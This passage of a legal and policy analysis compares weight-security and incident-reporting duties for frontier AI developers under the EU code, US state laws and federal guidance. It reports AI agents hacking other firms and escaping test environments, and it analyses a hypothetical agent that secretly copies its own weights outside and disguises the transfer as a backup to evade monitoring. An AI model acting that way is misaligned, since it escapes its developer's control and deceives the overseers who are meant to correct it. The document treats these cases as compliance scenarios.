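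*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois audit as an audit of the developer's compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it a safety audit of frontier models, which might suggest that the auditor tests the models themselves. The first description is more convincing, because the Act sets no minimum level of safety or security for an auditor to test against.

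To assess the security of model weights, the auditor will mainly compare the developer's practice with its published framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists cybersecurity among the subjects the framework must address. It also mentions rules in the Act on access and on reporting, retaining and publishing the audit results, so the public should learn at least something about what the auditor found.

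Auditing could work well when the promise is precise. Suppose a framework requires two approvals for every request to access the weights, and 1% of the year's requests had only one. An auditor who examines 60 requests at random has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.99^60) of finding at least one failure. With 300 requests, the chance rises to about 95%. This assumes that the logs are complete, so the auditor also needs to check for unlogged access.

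An auditor can do much less with a promise of "appropriate" security, because almost any set of controls might satisfy it. The public would learn very little from a clean report. Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a wider move from self-reporting to verification. Verification under the law covers whether companies keep their promises, but not whether those promises are good enough.

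The audits may matter more in the EU than in Illinois. If the auditor meets the EU code's definition of independence and examines security in enough depth, the developer should probably attach the audit report to its Model Report as an external security review. The AI Office could then use evidence gathered under Illinois law to judge whether the protection is adequate, which the Illinois auditor doesn't have to do.

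### When US secrecy meets EU reporting

A developer that works with US national security agencies may know things about its own security that it can't tell the AI Office. Measure 7.7 allows redactions in the Model Report if they are "required by national security laws to which Signatories are subject". The words "required" and "laws" make this a narrow exception. The code doesn't explain how the exception applies to particular cases, but its wording suggests the following answers.

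| Reason for withholding information | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|
| The information is classified, and disclosing it would be illegal | Yes |
| An export-control order covers technical details in the report | Probably |
| A voluntary agreement with an agency includes a nondisclosure clause | Doubtful, unless a secrecy law lies behind the clause |
| Officials have informally asked the company to stay silent | No |

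The exception also covers only Model Reports. Measure 1.4 requires developers to give the AI Office their unredacted framework, with no exception for national security. This should rarely be a problem, since a high-level description of security processes usually doesn't need classified details.

The position is harder to judge because the federal framework for reviewing new models is unpublished and, as Conner noted, it is unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction might justify a redaction if it were a binding order, but might not if the company had accepted it voluntarily.

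According to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the US administration informally asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, then reversed its position in October. The reversal is encouraging, but it concerns Britain and covers access to models rather than written reports about security, so it would be risky to treat it as permission to send the EU's AI Office findings from a US agency.

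The Commerce Department's June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic had more direct effects. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the order also cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, although some American companies kept access to the preview version of Mythos. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, after negotiations between Brussels and the company. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) puts the delay at three months. ENISA doesn't supervise model providers under the AI Act, but an order that bars all foreign nationals would presumably bar the AI Office's evaluators as well.

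A company's structure can add to the problem. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the EU, and its directors oversee systemic risk there. If an American agency gives the US parent classified information about a threat, the parent may be unable to share it even with those directors. The Irish company might then send the AI Office an incomplete report without knowing what is missing.

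Until the governments settle these questions, a provider about to sign an agreement with an American agency should ask for a clause that lets it make the disclosures required by the AI Act and the EU code. It should also ask the agency to state in writing which information the provider must withhold and under which law. If the agency can't name a law, the provider has little basis for using the exception in Measure 7.7.

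The provider should keep its own engineering records separate from anything the agency supplies. It can normally describe controls that it designed and tested itself, even if a classified warning prompted it to install them. Its Security Goal can define an attacker by the people, time and money available to it, as RAND does, without revealing what any intelligence service has been doing.

If the company must redact the Model Report, it should mark the gap, name the law that requires the redaction and describe the missing material as far as it can. California already requires much the same for published documents, so one redaction log could serve both regimes. The company could also agree on a secure channel with the AI Office before launch, because the code allows one and the 15 extra business days leave little time to negotiate.

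Someone who hasn't seen the redacted parts should then read the report and judge whether it still shows that the controls meet the Security Goal. If it doesn't, the company needs to add evidence it can disclose, such as a test by an outside firm with no access to classified information. Measure 7.7 can excuse a gap in the report, but Article 55 still requires the company to protect the weights adequately.

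## Reporting a theft or leak of weights

After a theft or leak, a developer has to work out whom to tell and how quickly. Suppose a large frontier developer has signed the EU code. On day 0, its security team finds a copy of an unreleased model's weights on a server the company doesn't control. The evidence points to an outside hacker. As far as anyone knows, nobody has run the stolen copy or been harmed.

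The EU code calls for developers to report a theft of weights within five days. California's law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury.

### The EU code's timetable

Measure 9.3 gives a signatory five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and it names exfiltration of model weights as an example. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights law. Theft may have a shorter deadline than a death because the thief could still be inside the network.

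The five days start when the company becomes aware that its model is involved. The code counts business days for some other documents, but these are calendar days, so a company that becomes aware on a Friday must report by the following Wednesday.

The team may not be sure at first that the file is theirs. A matching checksum would confirm it, but the checksum won't match if the thief has compressed the weights, and other tests could take days. Since the measure also covers links that a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood", it is safer to count the reporting deadline from the first credible match.

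Samwald and colleagues list seven things for the first report:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the available evidence of the model's involvement
- the company's response
- anything it recommends that the authorities do

A company that doesn't yet know how the thief got in can say so and still meet the deadline.

If the company files on day 5, it must send updates at least every four weeks, by day 33 and day 61. If it resolves the incident on day 80, the final report is due by day 140, and it must keep its records for at least five years. An incident counts as resolved once the company has repaired the harm, "if possible", and taken steps to assess and reduce the remaining risk. The company can therefore close the case while the thief still has the weights. If someone later uses the stolen copy in an attack,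 that would probably be a new incident with its own deadline.

The final report must include a root cause analysis, which covers the model outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that produced them. These details are more relevant when a model misbehaves than when someone steals its weights. For a theft by a hacker, the useful part is the account of which protections failed. The company needs logs from before day 0 to write that account, and it may have overwritten them if it keeps logs for only a few weeks.

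The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, suggests that the template lacks a clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final, so a company should add that label itself.

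US secrecy rules could cause more problems when a company reports a theft than when it writes its Model Report. Measure 9.2 allows redactions needed to comply with "other Union law", but has no exception for the national security laws of other countries. If an American agency gives the company classified information about the thief, the company can't use the exception in Measure 7.7 to leave it out, because that exception covers only Model Reports. The company can still report what its own engineers found.

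### Whether a bare theft is a "serious incident"

The AI Act's own duty is narrower than Measure 9.3 appears to be. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition in Article 3(49), which covers an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

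- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

In this case, the theft has not made anyone ill or shut down a power station. Stealing the weights alone probably doesn't affect fundamental rights, but it might if the thief also took customers' personal data. EU data protection law would then impose its own 72-hour reporting deadline.

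Harm to property is the best argument for treating the theft as serious. The company may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the model and has lost the secrecy that protected its investment. But it still has its own copy, and the Act doesn't explain whether "property" includes trade secrets. DLA Piper notes that many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague. The definition also requires an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system, which may not cover this theft, because the hacker got into a storage server and the model played no part.

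A theft that has not led to harm therefore probably falls outside Article 3(49)'s definition of a serious incident. It could meet that definition later if it leads to harm, even indirectly.

This creates a problem for the code, whose glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation. Commitment 9 is about serious incidents, so a signatory could argue that Measure 9.3 sets the deadline only for incidents that meet the Act's definition. On that reading, the five-day limit would apply to a theft that led to, say, serious property damage, but not to a theft alone.

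On the opposite, broad reading, the drafters named exfiltration because they considered it serious in itself. The glossary's definition includes "access or transfer" by an unauthorised actor and does not mention later harm. The code also includes an instruction to interpret it in light of its purpose, and a regulator can do far more about stolen weights before someone uses them. The text better supports the narrow reading, because the priority rule is explicit, but the measure makes much more sense on the broad one.

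The European Commission hasn't settled the point in its general guidance. Its draft on serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), covers high-risk AI systems and expressly leaves out the Article 55 duty.

The incidents of 2026 do not provide a clear precedent either. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was reportable but that future incidents may not be. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a training company's blog post, Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required the report OpenAI filed. OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about it anyway and was in contact with the company.

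Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. The theft case is harder to fit into the definition than those incidents, which had outside victims, because the only victim so far is the developer.

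A signatory should still report within five days. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal is unsure whether that will hold in practice, but not reporting is also risky, because the AI Office can demand information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A signatory loses little if it reports and the AI Office decides that it didn't have to. A provider that hasn't signed the code only has to satisfy the Act's definition, so it could more easily justify not reporting.

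A theft is also good reason for the signatory to reassess its framework at once instead of waiting for the annual review.

### California's four kinds of incident

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition of such an incident has four parts (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| Incident | Does it require actual harm? | Does it cover the theft? |
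|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of weights | Yes, death or bodily injury | No, because nobody is hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Yes | No |
| Loss of control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury | No, because the model did nothing |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | No, but it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk | No, for the same reason |

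Copying a model's weights does not by itself fall under the catastrophic-risk row. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property from a single incident. Property may be intangible, and a leading model could be worth that much. But the incident must also involve the model doing one of three things, none of which happens when someone only copies the file: helping someone create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

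If the thief uses the model on day 40 and someone is injured as a result, the theft becomes reportable in California. The developer has 15 days from discovering the critical safety incident, so if it learns of the injury and its connection to the theft that day, the report is due by day 55. The report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model, which is much less than the EU requires. The developer can file an amended report if it learns more.

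If the developer learns that such an incident is about to put someone's life or physical safety in serious danger, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It would be sensible to report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days as well, since the law doesn't clearly excuse the developer from doing so.

The 24-hour rule doesn't cover a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone, even when the danger is imminent, because such a theft isn't a critical safety incident. If the thief later announced that he would use the model to attack a hospital the next morning, SB 53 wouldn't require the company to call the police, though any responsible company would do so immediately.

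Legislators had reasons to set a high threshold. They wanted to avoid overburdening smaller companies, and a report about an unfixed weakness could itself leak. But according to the law's findings, reporting should inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". Stolen weights are such a risk, and the thief may pass copies to many others before anyone is injured.

Other parts of SB 53 can still apply to the developer when a theft leads to no further harm. If the developer promised in its published framework to notify the authorities of any theft, it must do so. If it claims after the theft that nobody has ever taken its weights, it would probably break the law's ban on materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

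### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. But Latham & Watkins describes the definitions of such an incident in California, New York and Illinois as materially identical, so the requirement of death or injury very probably excludes a bare theft from New York's and Illinois's reporting rules too.

Once New York's law is in force, a large developer could handle qualifying incidents with one procedure built around New York's deadline, which would also satisfy California's ordinary 15-day limit. The developer should check that deadline against SB 315 before the Illinois duties begin, and keep a separate, faster procedure for incidents with a 24-hour deadline.

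### Federal guidance and contractors' duties

In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary advice on handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. The advice followed a summer in which models from several companies escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

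NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' current term for AI. The ninth practice is to notify the government after coordinating with affected parties and before sharing information publicly. The practices are voluntary, so they set no legal deadline for notification.

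The practices deal with "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take, and that break the operator's rules or controls. A theft by a hacker isn't an SI control incident. A theft in which the hacker tricks the company's own agent into sending out the weights isn't primarily one either, because the agent is following an adversary's instructions. Both would count as ordinary cybersecurity incidents under NIST's existing definition, which covers threats to the confidentiality of information.

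NIST may publish more advice on outside attacks. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report that also covers cyberattacks on AI systems and listed updated incident guidelines and new resources for model developers among its future work.

The NSA calls the October practices particularly important for those protecting national security systems in the defence industry, but this does not require contractors to report breaches. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reports that upcoming federal rules will give contractors 72 hours to report breaches involving "controlled unclassified information", a category of sensitive government data.

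A developer's own commercial weights usually wouldn't be government data. But a version trained on military records might be, and the breach could also involve government data if the hacker got into files supplied by a government customer. The developer should therefore find out on day 0 what else was on the server. It should also read its defence contracts, which may contain their own reporting clauses.

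Another pending rule would require companies in critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransomware payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA planned to finalize the rule in September, but it was still awaiting White House review on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Whether a frontier developer would have to report a theft of weights depends on which companies and incidents the final text covers.

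### When a federal standard can replace California's

SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting standard in place of California's. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require reports to California.

The process has three steps:

1. The Office adopts a regulation that designates the federal standard.
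2. A developer declares to the Office that it intends to comply by following that standard.
3. California then treats the developer as compliant as long as it meets the federal standard. If it fails to meet the standard, it violates SB 53.

The Office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies, and the developer can also go back to reporting under the state rules.

The clause allows California to designate a guidance document as well as a law or regulation. Voluntary federal advice could therefore become enforceable against a developer that chose this route. The October practices would be a poor candidate for designation, because their definition of a control incident leaves out hackers, while SB 53 covers a hacker's theft that leads to injury. The pending rule for critical infrastructure concerns cyber incidents in general, so the Office might doubt that it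 is meant to address catastrophic AI risk.

None of this would require a report of a bare theft unless the designated standard were stricter than California's.

### If the model copies itself out

Suppose instead that an AI agent working on a research task copied its own weights to the outside server, with no hacker involved, and that nobody has been harmed.

The EU code also gives the company five days to report when a model transfers its own weights, because its definition of exfiltration covers this. Such a case fits Measure 9.3, which concerns whether the model's involvement led to the breach, more naturally than a theft by a person does. It also fits the start of the AI Act's definition of a serious incident better, since an AI system has malfunctioned. But the Act also requires one of the harms it lists, so its own reporting duty probably doesn't apply yet.

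In California, the duty to report depends largely on whether the agent deceived the company. If the agent disguised the transfer as a routine backup to get past the monitoring, the company could have to report the incident within 15 days even if nobody was hurt. The company would also have to conclude that the behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, which would be hard to deny when a frontier model has secretly copied itself outside its developer's control. The deception clause doesn't apply if the agent made the transfer openly because nothing blocked it.

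The clause excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That would cover a test that invites a model to deceive its monitors, but probably not a hacking test from which the model unexpectedly escapes, because that test was designed to measure something else.

The $1 billion threshold is also harder to apply here than in the hacker's case, because evading the developer's control is one of the acts in the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer would need to decide whether it has "lost" property if it still holds a copy. It probably hasn't, but a lawyer should decide that before the 15 days run out.

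The October practices clearly cover this version. They advise companies to identify and restrict channels through which agents could copy model weights, and the NSA lists the movement of sensitive data to unauthorised systems as an example of a control incident. To follow the advice, the company would notify the government. It should also verify and strengthen its containment before the agents resume work.

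### If someone gets in but takes no weights

In the last version, a hacker reaches the server that stores the weights, but the company finds no sign that they left.

The EU code's definition of exfiltration includes unauthorised "access" to weights in secure storage. On the broad reading of Measure 9.3, the five-day deadline therefore applies even if the weights aren't copied. Misuse of a login that reaches only the running model, as in the Mythos Preview case, isn't exfiltration under that definition, but it could still be a serious cybersecurity breach, because exfiltration is only one example. California's weight clause also covers unauthorised access to weights, but only if it results in death or injury.

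The company needs evidence before it says that no weights left its network. If the hacker was inside for six hours and the network could send out at most 10 megabits per second, he could have taken no more than 27 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, takes up about 144 gigabytes, so he couldn't have taken even a fifth of it. If the logs have gaps or the outbound limit had exceptions, the company should treat the incident as a possible theft and say in its first report what it doesn't know.

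An attempt in which the hacker never reached the weights is more likely to be a near miss. The code sets no separate deadline for near misses, but a signatory must consider relevant ones when it identifies systemic risks. It must also include any connected pattern of near misses in the final report on a later serious incident.

### Deadlines and triggers

The last three columns assume that nobody has come to harm.

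| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Hacker steals the weights | Model copies itself out | Hacker reaches the weights but takes none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Measure 9.3 | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration | 5 days from awareness; updates every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Report, on the broad reading | Report, on the broad reading | Report, on the broad reading |
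| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Serious incident as defined in Article 3(49) | Without undue delay | Probably no duty | Probably no duty | Probably no duty |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious physical injury is imminent | No duty | Duty if the model deceived the developer and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | No duty |
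| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Very probably the same as California | 72 hours | Very probably no duty | Probably as in California | Very probably no duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Very probably the same as California | Set by the Act | Very probably no duty | Probably as in California | Very probably no duty |
| October 2026 federal practices | SI control incident | Voluntary | Not covered | Notify the government | Not covered |
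| Upcoming rules for federal contractors | Breach involving controlled unclassified information | 72 hours | Only if such data is involved | Only if such data is involved | Only if such data is involved |
| Pending critical infrastructure rule | Substantial cyber incident at a covered company | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransomware payments | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |

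## Deciding which text to build a security programme to

A developer that answers to several regimes needs to give its engineers one set of instructions. It therefore makes more sense to design its controls around one text and then add whatever the others require than to write a separate security plan for each.

There are five candidates. The ratings in the table are rough.

| | EU code | State laws | RAND levels | Developers' own frameworks | Defence-contract framework |
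|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How specific is it? | High: defined attackers and 25 objectives | Low: one clause on weights | High: attackers and controls at five levels | Varies widely | Unknown |
| How enforceable is it? | Fairly high, through the AI Act | High for precise promises, low for vague ones | Not at all by itself | Low, except where state law applies | High for companies that sign |
| Which leading developers does it reach? | Most Western ones, but not Meta | Practically all large ones | Any that choose to use it | Twelve companies by December 2025 | Defence suppliers |
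| How high is the bar? | About SL3, perhaps higher for the leaders | No minimum | SL1 to SL5 | The company decides | Potentially the highest |
| How easily can it change? | Fairly easily, through interpretation | Slowly, by statute | When RAND publishes new work | Very easily | Probably slowly |

The EU code ranks first because it is the only candidate that does reasonably well on all five tests. The RAND levels come second. Nobody enforces them, but they are the best guide to what stronger security involves. The state laws are third and developers' own frameworks fourth. The defence-contract framework is last because nobody can build to it yet.

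This order suits a developer that sells in the EU. A company that stays out of the EU market has little reason to follow the code's reporting rules, and could start from the RAND levels and add the state requirements.

### The EU code

No other text combines a definition of the attacker, a minimum list of controls and a legal duty to protect the weights. When the code came out, CSET judged that its safety and security chapter set a minimum standard far beyond industry practice and had a good chance of influence outside Europe. The code applies to each model, and models large enough to fall under it cost so much to train that providers are unlikely to make different ones for other markets.

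That argument is even stronger for security. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a company that meets the code in Dublin but keeps a poorly guarded copy in Texas has gained little. A signatory therefore has to apply the code everywhere it stores the weights.

In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, the chapter's drafters called it the best framework of its kind but acknowledged difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. CSET's assessment carries more weight because the drafters were judging their own work.

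The main argument against the code is that it only partly sets the level of security required. Beyond criminals and insiders, each provider largely decides which attackers to expect, so two signatories can follow the same text and end up with very different security. Following the code also gives less legal protection than CSET suggested when it wrote of a "presumption of conformity", because under the code's own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

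Enforcement may also be limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that, days before the AI Office gained its powers, the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff. A unit of that size probably can't test many companies' defences itself, so the AI Office will depend heavily on Model Reports and outside experts.

### The state laws

ARI, a US advocacy group, made the fullest case against SB 53 in late 2025, arguing that the law would be an inadequate model for federal legislation. Its main complaint was that the law sets no minimum, so a company could in effect announce that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant.

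ARI also criticised the law for having no systematic check on whether companies keep their promises and no emergency powers if a model turns out to be dangerous. It quoted Governor Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that the law "does a little, not enough". ARI's objection that the law would be hard to update applies mainly to a federal version. ARI accepted that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could amend the law if necessary.

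Supporters reply that disclosure came first by design. After vetoing SB 1047, a stricter predecessor to SB 53 also written by Senator Scott Wiener, Newsom asked a group of experts for an evidence-based approach. They recommended "trust, but verify", according to Wiener's September 2025 press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53. The head of the AI company Elicit, a supporter Wiener quoted, said the law would help provide the evidence needed for informed policy decisions. Wiener also argued that turning voluntary commitments into law holds competitors to the same rules. He added that Californians can read what companies disclose, while the EU's fuller disclosures go privately to an agency.

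This is a reasonable defence of a first law, because legislators who don't know what companies do can easily set a bad minimum. But SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. ARI quoted the same experts' report, which said that transparency alone is not enough and independent verification is necessary.

Later laws give some support to both sides. Illinois took the next step by adding annual audits from 2028. New York, by contrast, replaced a minimum standard with disclosure. ARI had praised the version of the RAISE Act that legislators first passed for requiring reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity protections, but the amended act follows California and sets no minimum level of security.

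The state laws have two advantages over the EU code. They apply to large developers whether or not those developers sign anything, so they very probably cover Meta, and they let the public see at least part of what each company has promised. But a security team can't design a programme from a single clause about model weights. It should choose its controls first, then write the framework that state law requires, promising only what its tests show it can deliver.

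### RAND's levels, developers' frameworks and defence contracts

RAND's levels are most useful to a company that already meets the code's minimum and wants to know what to do next. If it decides that a foreign intelligence service is a realistic threat, it can look up what SL4 adds to SL3. The levels also give engineers, executives and regulators in different countries a common vocabulary.

RAND's security levels make a poor rulebook. RAND didn't write them as a compliance regime, and they leave out tampering. They also measure attackers by their people and money, which has become less reliable now that AI lets attackers hack with much less of both. Nobody is responsible for keeping the levels current. RAND has published related work since 2024, but a company that builds to the original levels has to decide for itself how an OC3 attacker would operate today.

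A developer's own framework fits its systems better than any outside text can. The developer can also change it within days of a new attack and include controls that legislators haven't thought of. Anthropic's cap on outgoing data, for example, came from its own security work. The main objection to relying on these frameworks is that the same freedom lets a company under commercial pressure lower its standard. The Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Copying a rival's framework is also risky, because its exceptions may reflect that company's circumstances.

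The defence-contract framework could eventually surpass the others, because its strictest tier must resemble the protection of national security systems and the government could enforce it by withholding contracts. But the framework will bind only defence suppliers, and the certification scheme it may build on took about six years to finish. A defence supplier can prepare by designing its systems so that it can easily add a stricter, separate environment for military customers.

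### How common practice becomes a legal standard

These texts refer to one another and to industry practice, so a change in one can alter what another requires. The EU code ties its requirements to current practice and research through two definitions. "Best practice" is whatever is "accepted amongst providers" of systemic-risk models as the best way to assess and reduce those risks at the time. "State of the art" means the leading edge of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

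A signatory's overall framework must be state of the art when the company adopts it and after every update. Security controls need only be "appropriate", which the glossary allows a company to achieve through best practice, the state of the art or something more advanced. But Samwald and colleagues say in the recitals that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless something less advanced can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Hardly any security measure can rule out theft, so that condition is very hard to meet. A signatory must also record why it chose a particular best practice or state-of-the-art measure, and show that record to the AI Office on request.

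California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of SB 53, requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The developer doesn't have to adopt any particular practice. The law encourages, but expressly doesn't require, disclosures in transparency reports that match or exceed industry best practice.

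Two-person approval for access to weights shows how a voluntary control can acquire legal force. The EU code doesn't list it, but the NSA recommends it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI say they require more than one person's approval. The process could continue like this:

1. Other providers adopt the control and come to regard it as the best protection against a rogue employee, which makes it a best practice under the code.
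2. A signatory without it now has to persuade the AI Office that its own measures against insiders are still appropriate.
3. In California, developers cite it as an industry-consensus practice and promise it in their frameworks.
4. The Attorney General can then fine a large developer that lets one person reach the weights alone.

At no point does a legislature have to act.

The process can also run in reverse. If most leading developers dropped two-person approval because it slowed their research, California's law would do little to stop them. Each company would publish the change with a justification, and the industry consensus would have changed to match.

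The EU code's standard is harder for the industry to lower. The code defines best practice by what providers accept as best rather than what most of them do, and a company that drops a control to save money may still believe that it works. But providers can change their minds, and the definition counts every provider of a systemic-risk model, including those that haven't signed the code. The state of the art is harder to lower because it includes research, so a published security design still counts after companies stop using it. The objectives in Appendix 4 and the attackers named in the code also stay the same whatever the industry does.

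Falling industry standards could therefore weaken the EU standard mainly above that minimum, where the dispute over state attackers lies. Google and Anthropic both recommend security at about SL4 for certain very advanced models, but mainly as a step for the whole industry to take together. If each company waits for the others, SL4 never becomes accepted practice, and every provider can cite its competitors as evidence that less security is appropriate. The AI Office could reply that research is ahead of company practice, but it would still have to show that a measure is "suitable and necessary", which is hard if no commercial service has ever used it.

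One company can also remove part of the minimum by publishing a strong model, because the code then exempts signatories' weaker models. This is less worrying than a general decline in security practice, because the strongest unpublished models stay covered.

### What developers use in practice

Companies' compliance documents are the best evidence of which texts developers use, but there are few of them. OpenAI's follows the EU code's headings, while Google's and Anthropic's safety frameworks use RAND's levels to describe how strong security should be. These documents suggest that developers take the subjects to cover from the law and the security levels from RAND.

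METR's sample policy supports the same conclusion. METR based the August 2025 version mainly on the final EU code, and partly on its own comparison of companies' policies. In the November 2025 version, METR added SB 53 as a source and marked which passages came from the EU rules, which from California's and which from neither. It also added a section on risk reports for internal use, a subject on which California requires regular summaries.

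Where the policy promises to meet both regimes, METR adds a footnote quoting California's clause on standards and best practices. This suggests that METR sees following the EU code as one way to address that clause. The argument is sensible because many leading developers have signed the code, although their agreement isn't quite an industry consensus.

The August version also kept RAND's SL3 after the code's drafters had removed it from the Security Goal. The imaginary developer had to reach SL3 before developing a model with a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. METR stressed that the code didn't prescribe this tier or its safeguards, and that developers could choose others.

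The template needs changes before a company adopts it. METR said in November that it didn't believe the policy was state of the art or would reduce risks to acceptable levels. The EU code requires both, so by METR's own account a signatory that only filled in the blanks would fall short. The template shows that an experienced evaluator thought one document could serve both regimes, with the code providing most of the structure, but it doesn't prove that any developer has used it.

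In a 2025 Oxford project, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues matched quotations about existing industry practice to the code's safety and security measures, and listed the measures with fewer than three relevant quotations. A mapping like this can help a security team find precedents, and help the AI Office test a provider's claim that nobody else uses a particular control. But a quotation shows only that a company has described a practice, and the company may not follow it. One or two quotations are also weak evidence that providers in general accept a practice as best.

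According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging on regulating frontier models through safety frameworks that developers implement and publish. If so, the regimes are converging on a type of document, but they could still differ on how strong a developer's security must be.

### What could change the ranking

#### A federal law

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals before members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

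| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet safety standards set by the government |

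The SAFE AI Act would be the most likely to replace the EU code as American developers' first choice. Evaluators working inside a company could observe its day-to-day handling of weights, which the AI Office can't do from a written report. The draft would also let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow, giving companies time to strengthen security before the next model. Its effect on theft would depend on whether the government's safety standards covered the weights as well as the model's behaviour.

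The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, which would be December 2028 if Congress passed it in June 2027. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but developers couldn't use those orders as a guide to building a secure data centre.

The MONITOR Act could have a similar effect if the regulator made good security a condition of approval. The revised FRONTIER Act would change the ranking least, because it sets no binding standards.

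None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a developer shouldn't put off its Californian framework in the hope that Congress will replace it. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 had instead aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

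The White House may influence developers' security sooner than Congress does. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force, a body working on AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If those auditors examine security, they will need a text to measure it against, and the one they choose would become much more important in practice, even without a new law.

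#### A harmonised EU standard

A harmonised standard would give providers a presumption of compliance, which the code doesn't provide, so many signatories would probably move to it. The code's recitals already let signatories rely on international standards to the extent that those standards cover the chapter's provisions.

The new standard could be better or worse than the code. It would settle the code's biggest open question if it defined a test for each class of attacker, including states. But if it only listed controls, a company could earn the presumption without checking whether those controls would stop an attacker. Companies often help write technical standards, so common practice could also enter the law through the standard. A developer can protect itself by keeping its Security Goal and attack tests even if the standard doesn't require them.

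#### A first enforcement case

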